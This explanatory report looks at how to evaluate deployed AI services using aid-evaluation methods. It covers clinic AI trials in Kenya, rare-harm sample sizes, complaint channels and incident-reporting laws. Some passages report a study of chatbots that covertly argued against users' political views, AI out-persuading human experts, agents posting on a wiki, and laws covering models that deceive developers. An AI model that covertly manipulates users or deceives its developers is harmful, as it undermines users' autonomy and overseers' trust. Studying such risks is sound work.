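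A difference-in-differences estimate is right only if the site would have followed the regional trend without the project. The project had chosen its villages partly for their political support and community involvement, so they might have improved faster anyway. The surveys also came from different years, so Clemens and Demombynes had to assume steady change between them. They present their figures as better than the before-and-after ones but not a reliable measure of what the project achieved.

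The project had acknowledged that firmer conclusions would need comparison villages, and it planned one for each of ten sites. But it collected no data in the comparison villages at the start, and by its own calculations the study could reliably detect only a fall in child mortality of 40% or more. The project had earlier argued that studying villages without helping them was unethical. Clemens and Demombynes reply that it couldn't afford to help every village in Africa, so some would go without help whether or not anyone studied them.

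### Ways to build a comparison

In a randomised trial, the programme is assigned by chance. The groups may still differ, but only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. Clemens and Demombynes suggested picking about 20 pairs of similar village groups and drawing lots within each pair. They estimated that this could detect an effect of about ten percentage points. They also estimated that surveying a pair four times over 15 years would cost $240,000, compared with the $1.5 million it cost to run the project in a single village.

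A city can't easily keep residents away from a public chatbot, but it can randomly choose which residents to tell about it. Suppose it writes about the chatbot to a random half of the households that seem entitled to housing benefit. Among those who get the letter, 30% use the chatbot and 6% receive a new award. Among the rest, the figures are 10% and 5%. The letter has added 20 users and one award per 100 households, which suggests five extra awards for every 100 households that used the chatbot because of the letter. This estimate is valid only if the letter affects claims solely by getting households to use the chatbot. A letter that mentions housing benefit may itself prompt a claim, so the other half should get a letter about the benefit that doesn't mention the chatbot.

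**Staggered rollouts** suit programmes that everyone will eventually receive. The city could open the chatbot to 20 districts in random order and each month compare the districts that have it with those still waiting. The order has to be random, because starting with the most enthusiastic districts would repeat the Millennium Villages' mistake. The comparison ends when the last district joins, so a one-year rollout can't measure the chatbot's effects after three years.

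**Contribution analysis**, developed by the Canadian evaluator John Mayne, is for cases with no comparison group, such as a chatbot launched for everyone on the same day. Evaluators start from the theory of change, list the other things that could have produced the result, and look for evidence that distinguishes between the explanations. If higher rents caused the rise in claims, claims by post and telephone should have risen too. Claims should have dropped when the chatbot went offline for two weeks in March, and recovered afterwards, if the chatbot was the cause.

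Such evidence can show that the chatbot probably contributed, but not whether it was responsible for 500 awards or 3,000. A city that wants good news can also fit a plausible story to almost any set of facts. The evidence is therefore more convincing if the evaluators write down what each explanation predicts before they see the data.

### Four levels of evaluation

A randomised trial takes time and money, which are wasted if the chatbot gives wrong answers or nobody opens it. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, therefore proposes the four levels of evaluation to which IDinsight wants to add a process evaluation. The Agency Fund, which finances and helps build such products, developed the framework with the Center for Global Development and J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials. The table applies the framework to the city's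 chatbot.

| Level | Question | Possible measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI respond as intended? | Share of answers that are correct | Whether residents understand the answers or act on them |
| Product | Do people use it as intended? | Conversations and return visits | Whether people come back because the first answer was no help |
| User | Does it change what users think, feel or do? | Share of users who send in a claim | Whether the claims succeed, and what happens to people who don't use it |
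| Impact | Are lives better than they would have been without it? | Difference in hardship between random groups | Rare harms, slow effects, and the reason for the result |

The framework's example of a model evaluation is a test of an AI helpline for pregnant women. Experts write ideal answers to typical messages, and evaluators score the AI's answers against them. For instance, a woman who reports a headache, vomiting and blurred vision should reach a nurse at once. Developers can repeat this test after every change, which is much harder with a call centre staffed by people.

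In a 2025 guide from The Agency Fund, Abrol and colleagues write that technology companies typically stop evaluating after the second level, engagement, because it predicts their success. But engagement doesn't always mean that users benefit. A pupil may use an AI tutor every day and learn less than before because the tutor does the thinking. The guide therefore recommends checking whether pupils set goals and reflect on their work, as well as how long they use the tutor.

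Letrus, an AI platform that comments on pupils' essays, has been evaluated at the impact level. In a randomised trial in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, pupils who used it wrote more essays, had more individual contact with their teachers and scored higher on national writing tests. The state then extended the platform to all its schools. Part of the benefit came from teachers, who had more time for individual pupils, so the trial doesn't show what the software would achieve without them.

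Few organisations measure what a deployed system changed. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed teams that build AI for health, justice and public services. The teams tended to start with their most serious uncertainty rather than work up from level one. They mostly judged impact by early signs, such as whether forms were completed or, at one women's health service, whether patients' symptoms cleared up.

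Starting with the biggest risk is sensible, but early signs of a system's effect still need to be compared with what happens without it. Most people who visit a clinic with a minor illness soon feel better whatever the clinic does. In the Kenyan clinics described next, about 96% of the patients who answered a follow-up call said they were better, whether or not their care had involved AI. The figure for the AI patients alone would have looked impressive, but it would not have shown that the AI helped.

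### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. In early 2025 it introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to read the officer's notes during a visit. A green mark means the model has found no problem, and a yellow one comes with advice. A red one requires the officer to read a warning before going on, but the officer still makes every decision.

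Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, which gave an AI decision-support tool to a random half of its clinicians. Doctors who didn't know which visits had involved AI reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the tool.

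Giving clinicians the tool wasn't enough to get serious warnings resolved. In the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings left almost as many serious ones unresolved as colleagues for whom the tool ran silently. After Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against their peers, the share of visits that ended with a serious warning unresolved fell to 20% among those who could see the warnings, compared with 40% in the other group. The main results therefore measure the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

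The reviewers judged care from notes alone, and notes were longer in the AI group, so some clinicians may have looked better because they wrote more down. Longer notes can't explain the whole improvement, since reviewers also found fewer wrong prescriptions. When AI models graded the same kind of notes, one model's grades showed about 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' grades. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the larger figure, because an AI model had already helped shape the notes the AI graders read.

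In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain the difference, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. Of the patients who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. Some patients are evidently satisfied when they get the pills they expected. A clinic that judged its doctors by how few patients went elsewhere could reward bad prescribing.

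A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), was designed to measure patients' health. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

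Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in failures with AI, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, and the 23% is the reduction in the odds of failure after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

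Experts again judged the AI group's notes to be better, and its recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate. The trial found no difference in how often feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, but that comparison included few patients. Officers also had no extra incentive to follow the tool. In a review of 1,000 red warnings, they followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%.

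The trial was large enough to show that a big benefit is unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the trial, told a reporter that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The trial gives much less information about rare harms. Its summary describes the tool as safe because reviewers linked no death or hospital admission to it. But if the tool had seriously harmed one patient in every 1,600, a trial of 4,693 patients would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing no such case. At Penda, which has around 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 250 harmed patients a year. Agweyu and colleagues warn in their discussion that finding no difference in such events doesn't show that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

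### Covert and open persuasion

The Penda trials measured an intended benefit, but a trial can also measure a feared harm, such as a chatbot secretly steering its users' politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one randomly assigned group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up. A second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly, and a third was the control.

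The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on the researchers' three-question index, equivalent to about one percentage point. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

This design could detect small effects. The covert result had a standard error of 0.018, and an experiment has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, or 0.05 standard deviations here. The 95% confidence interval ran from about zero to 0.069, so covert persuasion may have had no effect, and its effect was probably no more than a fifth of the open conversation's.

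The covert figure is an average over everyone assigned to that chatbot, including people who seldom or never discussed the subject. It is therefore a good estimate of such a chatbot's effect on its users over eight weeks, but a poor measure of how persuasive it was when the subject came up. The figure also covers only one policy, and views on a new local issue might change more easily. A company could also design its chatbot to raise the subject itself. Even a one-point shift, which among 50 million users would be equivalent to half a million people changing their minds, could matter in a close vote.

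Experiments that assign people to a conversation with a persuader can give a much more alarming answer. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind with 6,923 people, in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured what AI can do once a person is listening, while Velez and colleagues measured how much covert argument achieves in ordinary use.

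### How many people it takes to find a rare harm

Suppose a harm, such as an emergency hospital visit after bad advice, happens to 1 in 10,000 people over some period without an AI service and to 2 in 10,000 with it. A trial compares two groups of *n* people each. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real one. The number needed in each group is:

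*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002:

*n* = 7.85 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.00000001 ≈ 235,000.

The trial needs so many people because almost nobody in it comes to harm. With 235,000 people in each group, researchers expect about 23.5 cases without the service and 47 with it. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 8.4 (the square root of their sum, 70.5). The expected difference of 23.5 is 2.8 times that, which is just enough.

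| Rate without the service | Rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 23.5 million |

These numbers are correct only if each person is randomly assigned separately. The Penda trial randomised clinical officers, each with about 90 patients in the analysis, and patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Even a correlation of 0.01 between those results would increase the required number of patients by nearly 90%. The problem is worse with villages. Clemens and Demombynes remark that comparing 300 households in one village with 300 in another is closer to a study of two cases than of 600.

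Most aid programmes can't enrol 470,000 people. Penda would take more than a year to do so, even if it enrolled the patient at every visit and no patient came twice. An AI service with 100 million users would need to enrol less than 0.5% of them, and it can assign them automatically.

But a service's logs don't record hospital visits. The company would have to ask users or get their consent to link their accounts to health records. If only 38.5% replied, as in the first Penda study's AI group, the company would need about 610,000 people in each group to get 235,000 replies. Even that wouldn't help if the people who were harmed were the least likely to reply.

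A company also has to choose the right comparison. The usual A/B test shows which of two versions is worse, but not whether both do harm. If both versions flatter people equally, the test will show no difference. To measure the effect of the service itself, the company needs what The Agency Fund calls a holdout test, in which some people go without the AI.

### What limits a trial

The groups in a trial may affect each other, which is called **spillover**. Clinicians at Penda worked side by side, and one reported that better notes by AI users had influenced colleagues without the tool. This makes the groups more alike and hides part of the tool's effect. Spillover can also exaggerate a benefit. If the city's chatbot brings in 4,000 extra claims, households without it may wait longer for their money, and the gap between the groups would grow partly because the control group was worse off.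 Randomising whole districts reduces contact between groups, but the trial would need more people, and a queue at a shared benefits office would still affect every district.

**Slow effects.** Fourteen days is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but not whether clinicians gradually lose skills because they rely on the tool. Benefits can also fade. Clemens and Demombynes cite a Chinese anti-poverty project whose villages were clearly ahead of others when it ended. Five years later, living standards had improved just as much in villages the project had never reached. Keeping a small group without the service for years would help detect slow effects, but people may refuse to go without it or find the AI elsewhere.

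In the 2026 Penda trial, patients and clinical officers gave written consent. For the earlier study, an ethics committee accepted the clinics' general consent form, because Penda was introducing the tool anyway and the study used routine records. Informed consent is harder to get in studies of covert persuasion, because telling people exactly what the chatbot will do would spoil the experiment. AI companies often compare versions on users who have agreed only to general terms of service. That may be acceptable when testing the colour of a button, but not when the company suspects that a version makes some users more depressed.

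The defence of leaving some villages untreated is also weaker for software, because a company can often give it to everyone at little extra cost. A better reason to have some people wait is that nobody yet knows whether the system helps or harms them.

**Retired versions.** The Penda trial ended in July 2025, but its results appeared almost a year later, in 2026, by which time developers had released better models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for that moment. The early measurements that the Center for Global Development suggested would be quicker, but the Penda results are a reason for caution. Better notes looked like a good predictor of better health, yet patients' health didn't measurably improve. A trial could instead randomise access to the service and let the model change during the trial. The result would then describe the service as people experience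 it over a year, though it couldn't show which version caused any benefit or harm.

**Grave harms.** A trial can detect a harm only if the harm happens. In the calculation above, about 24 extra people would come to harm before researchers learned that the risk had doubled. Drug trials limit such harm by checking results along the way and stopping early if one group is doing clearly worse. For an AI system that might help somebody release a dangerous virus, no stopping rule is good enough, since the first case could be a catastrophe. A control group wouldn't help either, because an epidemic would infect people in both groups. For harms like these, developers have to rely on tests before release and on detecting earlier steps towards the harm, such as a user's requests for help with a dangerous experiment.

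## Complaints and incident reports

Even a realistic test finds only the faults its designers thought to look for. The city's targets cover accuracy, conversations and payments, but not a receptionist who sends people home because the chatbot has already answered them. Anyone turned away like this knows about the problem the same day. Aid agencies ask the people affected because their complaints can be about anything, including failures that no indicator was designed to catch.

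### Complaint lines, the Inspection Panel and scorecards

A complaint channel may be a phone number, a locked box or a desk at a food distribution site. It suits problems that one person can describe and one office can fix, such as a missing ration or a nurse who demands a bribe. People use it only if they know what they are entitled to and expect somebody to act.

The World Bank's Inspection Panel deals with larger grievances. Since 1993, groups of two or more people have been able to complain to it that a project has harmed or may harm them because the Bank broke its own policies. The panel reports to the Bank's board, not to the managers who run the projects. It receives a handful of complaints in a typical year, often from groups helped by a charity. In 2015, residents along a Bank-financed road in western Uganda complained that construction workers had sexually abused teenage girls.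 A count of kilometres paved would not have revealed this. The Bank cancelled its funding that December.

Community scorecards gather feedback without relying on anyone to complain. Researchers or a charity survey households and the local clinic, then present the results at a village meeting. Residents and staff agree on what each will do better, and the organisers return months later to check whether they have.

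All three depend on people believing speaking up is worthwhile. In a 2015 survey of Ugandans, 21% had contacted a local councillor in the past year, but only 14% thought their representatives often or always tried to listen to people like them.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson published the best-known test of scorecards, *Power to the People*, in 2009. They randomly chose half of 50 rural clinics in nine districts of Uganda for the programme. Communities received report cards comparing their clinic with others and with national standards on things like whether it had drugs in stock. Residents and staff drew up a plan over three meetings, and the organisers came back after six months.

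A year after the programme began, participating clinics saw more patients, waiting times were shorter and staff were absent less often. Although the programme supplied no medicine, deaths of children under five were 33% lower than in the comparison communities. A later paper from the same project gives the figure as 26%.

In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) report that a larger trial, which copied the programme as closely as possible, did not reproduce the fall in deaths.

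| | First trial | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Programme began | 2004 | 2014 |
| Clinics compared | 50 in 9 districts | 187 in 16 districts |
| Households surveyed | About 5,000 | 7,288 |
| Results measured after | 1 year, and again after more than 4 | 8 and 20 months |
| Under-five deaths per 1,000 births in Uganda at the start | 117 | 59 |
| Use of clinics | About 20% more outpatients | No measurable change |
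| Deaths of children under five | 33% lower after a year | No measurable change |

The later trial found that clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs, and that their patients were a little more satisfied. But residents didn't monitor their clinics more or put more pressure on them. The small improvements seem to have come from staff responding to the programme itself.

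### Why the results differed

Raffler and colleagues favour the explanation that child mortality in Uganda had halved between the two trials, leaving fewer deaths for better care to prevent. In the later trial, the programme did reduce child deaths in the areas where mortality had been highest at the start. A similar programme in Sierra Leone, where mortality was higher still, also reduced child deaths. More people used the clinics in the successful trials in both countries, which may be how the programmes saved lives.

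Another explanation is that villagers have little power over a nurse. They can't dismiss her, cut her pay or easily go elsewhere. They also can't tell whether an empty drug cupboard is her fault or the government's, and she has reason to blame the government. The effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local officials, who had authority over the staff, came to the meetings. But officials chose whether to attend, so their presence may not have caused the difference.

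Low attendance doesn't explain the contrast. Fewer than 20% of households in the programme's villages had even heard of the later trial's meetings, but attendance was also low in the first trial, whose meetings drew people from only about 6% of households.

The first result may also have been partly luck. With 25 clinics in each group, a few healthier communities on one side can make a large difference. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2016), in *Power to the people?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced the published results, but found that vaccination rates were already higher in the programme's communities before it started. The estimated effects on child deaths and weight became smaller and less certain once they allowed for where one of the charities involved had already been working.

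However, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017) found that under-five mortality was still 23% lower more than four years after the programme began. This makes a brief accident of timing unlikely. But the study followed the same 50 communities, so any lasting advantage that one group gained from the original random assignment would still be there.

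The same paper tested a cheaper version in 25 other communities, with meetings but no figures on the clinic's performance. It had little effect. Residents without the figures mostly asked for outside help, such as more money, while those who had them focused on absent staff, opening hours and waiting times. The trial of the cheaper version was too small to detect anything less than a very large fall in deaths, but for several outcomes, including infant deaths, the results of the two versions differed by more than chance would explain.

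Information may therefore be necessary, but residents in the later trial received it too and still applied no more pressure. Researchers running programmes like this measured such pressure in five places, and it rose only in the first Ugandan trial. *The impact of community-based monitoring on public service delivery* (Mogues, Van Campenhout and colleagues, 2023) tested public meetings called barazas in Uganda and found no significant effect on services overall, although farming services improved.

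The first trial's result may well have been real for Uganda in 2004, but it is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere. An AI company that publishes a scorecard and waits for users to demand improvements has even less reason to expect success, because its users seldom meet. Users can sometimes switch to a competitor, which villagers rarely could, but residents who need the city's benefits office have no alternative.

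### How AI incidents become known

A user who gets a bad answer from an AI system can press a thumbs-down button or write to the company, which may not make the complaint public. Other incidents become public through researchers, lawsuits or the press. For example, outsiders found that OpenAI's agents had been posting on a German wiki.

Several public databases collect such cases, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to be recorded than one that gives a thousand people slightly wrong tax advice.

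The databases also use different criteria, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite, and the term "AI incident" has no settled definition, so two databases can show different trends even if neither contains errors. No central body receives all reports, and some workshop participants didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Companies have little to gain by filling these gaps. The reasons Rao and colleagues list are competitive pressure, paperwork and the low priority companies give to openness that benefits the whole industry.

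### Rules on reporting serious incidents

The law can change this calculation by making reports compulsory. These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after the provider learns of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies on paper since August 2026 |
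| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, as above | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing, to the state's emergency office | Theft of a model or loss of control over it that causes injury or death; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
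| New York's RAISE Act | The largest developers, to the state | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Like the EU's monitoring duty, Article 73 already applies, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. The amendment that delayed those rules also postponed a separate duty on deployers to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, though deployers are often the first to hear of them.

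The guidance is late as well. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance meant to align its reports with the OECD's framework. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events up to at least late May 2026, the Commission had not published the final version. It did issue a reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025.

These laws focus on serious events. If the city's chatbot wrongly tells a resident that she can't claim housing benefit, nobody has to report the mistake to California's emergency office or its equivalent elsewhere. In Europe it might have to be reported if the system were high-risk and the error breached a duty that protects fundamental rights, but a chatbot that only gives information may fall outside the high-risk class.

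The European deadlines also start only when the provider learns of an incident. A provider that never looks for harm has nothing to report, so a reporting duty is weak without a duty to monitor.

### What a number of complaints means

Suppose the city receives 40 complaints about its chatbot in the first year and 80 in the second. A newspaper may conclude that the chatbot has become twice as bad. But the number of complaints is the product of three others:

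*complaints = conversations × share that go wrong × share of those that lead to a complaint*

A change in any of the three could have doubled the total:

| | Conversations | Share that go wrong | Share of those that lead to a complaint | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20,000 | 5% | 4% | 40 |
| Second year, if use doubled | 40,000 | 5% | 4% | 80 |
| Second year, if errors doubled | 20,000 | 10% | 4% | 80 |
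| Second year, if people complained more readily | 20,000 | 5% | 8% | 80 |

Only the third row is bad news about the chatbot. The last row may be good news, since it could mean that more residents have found the complaint form or begun to trust that somebody reads it. A fall in complaints can mean that people have given up.

The city can find out which explanation is right because its logs record the number of conversations and caseworkers already grade a random sample of answers each month. A public incident database contains reported incidents, but not how often people used the system or an estimate of how many incidents went unreported. A rise in its total may simply reflect more users or more interest from journalists.

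Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose in *Position* that governments collect data on how people use AI and link it to data on incidents. This would provide the denominator for incident rates and allow fairer comparisons between products. It wouldn't show what share of incidents people report, which requires a random sample of users or conversations.

Until regulators have such figures, they shouldn't rank companies by the number of incidents they report. The company with the easiest complaint form would look the most dangerous, and it could easily improve its rank by making the form harder to find.

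### When the person harmed doesn't know

If the chatbot wrongly tells a resident that she qualifies for housing benefit, she will apply, be rejected and perhaps complain. If it wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply. She would then lose money but have no reason to complain, because the answer would look correct to her.

Complaints therefore overrepresent some errors, and a team that responds to them can make the service worse. Suppose the chatbot wrongly encourages 200 people in a year and wrongly discourages another 200, the most that the city's 1% limit allows in 20,000 answers. 38 of the wrongly encouraged people complain, but only 2 of the wrongly discouraged people do, and those 2 perhaps found out because a friend told them the truth. The team sees 40 complaints, nearly all about false hope, and makes the chatbot more cautious.

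The next year it wrongly encourages 100 people and wrongly discourages 400. If people complain at the same rates as before, the city receives 19 complaints from the first group and 4 from the second. Complaints have fallen from 40 to 23 without anyone trying to manipulate the figure, while these errors have risen from 400 to 500 and twice as many people have missed out on money they were due.

The same problem affects job applicants whom an AI system screens out, and patients whose symptoms it wrongly classifies as harmless. Automated searches of chat logs for annoyed replies will miss these cases too, because the users aren't annoyed. Measuring satisfaction doesn't reveal them either. Patients in the later Ugandan trial became more satisfied even though their health did not measurably improve.

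### Looking for people who don't complain

The most useful aid practice here is to ask people who haven't come forward. Raffler and colleagues drew their households from village lists rather than from clinic patients. When the study began, only 45% of households that had needed treatment in the past year had gone to a government health centre, while 32% had seen a traditional healer or treated themselves. A survey of clinic patients would have missed most of the people who could explain why they stayed away.

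The city can do something similar with its logs. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 answers tell people that they don't qualify, and 200 of those are wrong. A random sample of 500 from all the answers will contain about five of these errors. A random sample of 500 from only the 2,000 will contain about 50, which is enough to show what kinds of household the chatbot gets wrong. Caseworkers can check these answers without relying on the people who received them to notice a mistake.

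To correct the errors, the city also has to find the people affected. It could offer everyone who is refused a free second check if they leave a phone number. Those who accept won't be typical, and some people will reasonably not want to give a benefits office their number, so the city still needs the random sample. A household survey can reach people who never used the chatbot, including those who relied on the telephone line it replaced.

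**Explaining each refusal** would help people recognise an error themselves. If the chatbot states the income limit it applied and the income it assumed, a resident can see that it counted her son's wages by mistake. The Ugandan communities that had figures for their clinic's performance also asked for more practical changes than those without. But the later trial gives reason not to rely on information alone, and a tired parent with a complicated claim may not check the arithmetic.

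### Protecting people who report

People also keep quiet about harm they have noticed. A villager may need the same nurse next month, and a claimant may fear that a complaint will delay her payment. The Inspection Panel keeps complainants' names confidential on request. The city could send complaints to an ombudsman outside the benefits office, who would pass on the details of the error without the claimant's name. This works less well when the details identify the claimant, so the city also needs a rule against retaliation and somebody to enforce it.

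Employees of AI companies need stronger protection because they may know about incidents that users could not detect. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Such rules matter most for systems that companies use only internally, since those have no outside users to complain.

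Companies that report incidents may need protection too. A regulator can promise that a prompt, honest report won't by itself lead to a fine, and reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment. The promise shouldn't cover the harm itself, or a company could escape responsibility for a reckless release by reporting the harm on time.

Reports are worth protecting only if somebody acts on them. Stein and Dunlop note that incident reporting in healthcare works best alongside standard corrective actions. For the chatbot, this could mean that after one confirmed wrongful refusal, the city must search the logs for every other household given the same wrong answer. A single complaint could then lead the city to hundreds of people who did not know they had grounds to complain.

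## Results-based management and the limits of control

The city now has targets, graded answers, an audit of new awards and a file of complaints, but it still has to decide how to act on them. Since the 1990s, aid agencies have mostly organised such decisions through results-based management. An agency sets targets, measures results as the work goes on, and uses the measurements to decide what to expand, change or stop. Vähämäki, Hilgert and colleagues, in *Lessons for development research beyond results reporting*, describe the promise of this approach as a learning loop, in which the results of one round of work improve the plan for the next.

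### What agencies did with their results

Agencies have become better at collecting results than at using them. In the OECD's *Learning from Results-Based Management Evaluations and Reviews* (2019), Vähämäki and Verger compared evaluations of donors' results-based management systems from 2015 to 2018 with earlier ones. Donors had built results into their planning, projects and reports, and some evidence linked better monitoring to better project ratings. But they used results unevenly for learning and setting direction. They also tended to measure what was easy to measure, put accountability before learning, and become so rigid that they hindered new ideas. Earlier reviews had noted many of these difficulties.

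Britain's aid watchdog came to a similar view of DFID, then the country's aid ministry. According to Devex's *3 big problems with how we think about results and development*, the watchdog found that DFID knew better than ever when and where it spent money, but not what the spending achieved.

Accountability and learning compete partly because the totals a minister reports to parliament, such as the number of children vaccinated, don't show a clinic manager why patients have stopped coming. The OECD's *Strengthening the results chain* similarly finds that agency-wide figures often lose their connection with what happened in a particular country.

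Writing down lessons doesn't ensure that people apply them. World Bank staff or consultants prepare a report at the end of every project, yet a Center for Global Development essay by Levine and Savedoff describes the Bank as good at generating lessons and mediocre at applying them. The evaluation funder 3ie argues that producing evidence and using it are separate abilities, and that development organisations have invested mostly in producing it.

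More recent research suggests that agencies do learn, but mostly during planning. *No need to wait for reporting* (Vähämäki, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with staff at 15 aid organisations. Staff learned most when they met to argue about a theory of change and looked for evidence because they had a decision to make. They often experienced reporting as filling in a rigid template. Interviews show when people think they learn, which may differ from when their decisions improve. Still, the finding suggests an inexpensive change for the city, which is to discuss the graded answers when it writes the next contract as well as putting them in an annual report.

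### The case against tight control

Andrew Natsios ran the US aid agency, USAID, in the early 2000s and came to believe that measurement was crowding out its work. In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*, Natsios (2010) blames the "counter-bureaucracy", his name for the auditors, lawyers, budget officials and congressional committees that oversee the agency. He accuses them of "Obsessive Measurement Disorder", a belief that counting everything will improve decisions. In the late 1980s, one USAID officer asked colleagues back from the field how they spent their weeks and reported that routine requirements took up almost all their time.

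Natsios argues that the easier an aid programme is to measure, the less it transforms a country. An agency can count the children it vaccinates, but it has much more trouble measuring whether a health ministry has learned to run its own vaccinations, which may not become clear until the aid has ended. Health's share of American aid rose from about 6% in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008, while programmes for the rule of law and good government received 8% in 2009. Natsios suspects this happened partly because health results are easier to measure.

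The spending figures are weak evidence for this, because the AIDS epidemic was also a good reason to spend more on health. One of Natsios's own examples also suggests that results can often be measured, but not as soon as politicians want them. In 2001, USAID's health staff told him that a new network of Afghan clinics would need six or seven years to show measurable results. By 2008, deaths of children under five had fallen by 26%.

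The political scientist Dan Honig tested a more precise version of the argument. *Actually Navigating by Judgment* (Honig 2020) describes an alternative to tight control called "navigation by judgment", in which field staff steer a project by what they know instead of following central orders or targets set in advance. This should help most when the setting is unpredictable, so a plan soon goes out of date, and when the results are hard to verify, so a target rewards the wrong work.

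Field staff also have what economists call soft information, which they can't prove to a distant manager. For example, an aid worker may sense that a friendly minister is about to lose his job and start working more closely with career officials. If a manager demands proof first, the worker can't provide it until the minister has gone.

*When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2018) analyses over 9,000 aid projects from 1994 to 2013, drawn from Honig's database of more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies. All the agencies did worse in more fragile countries, but the drop was much smaller for those with more freedom from political control. For the most constrained agency, the model predicts ratings over half a point lower, on a six-point scale, in a country as fragile as Nigeria than in one as stable as Armenia.

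In an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Honig compares two projects that tried to improve local government in South Africa. USAID sent trainers to give sessions on set topics, such as managing debt, and counted the people who attended. It met its targets, but little changed, and one long-serving municipal manager whose staff had received the training couldn't remember USAID. DFID placed advisers in the municipalities for long periods and let the advisers decide what needed fixing. They achieved only some of what DFID had hoped, but the national government used the project as a model for its own programme.

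*A new perspective on aid delivery* (2018), a Devpolicy Blog review of Honig's book, describes another pair of projects in which targets did better. USAID's focus on measured outputs worked well for preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies, while DFID's open-ended approach failed in the same setting. Honig supports targets, and even payment for results, when an agency can measure what it wants. He gives roads and vaccines as examples, though Gavi's experience shows that even vaccine counts need checking.

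### What the ratings can't show

The weakness of Honig's main result is that it depends largely on the agencies' own ratings of their projects. Some ratings came from staff, some from evaluation departments and some from outside evaluators, and no one measured all the projects in the same way.

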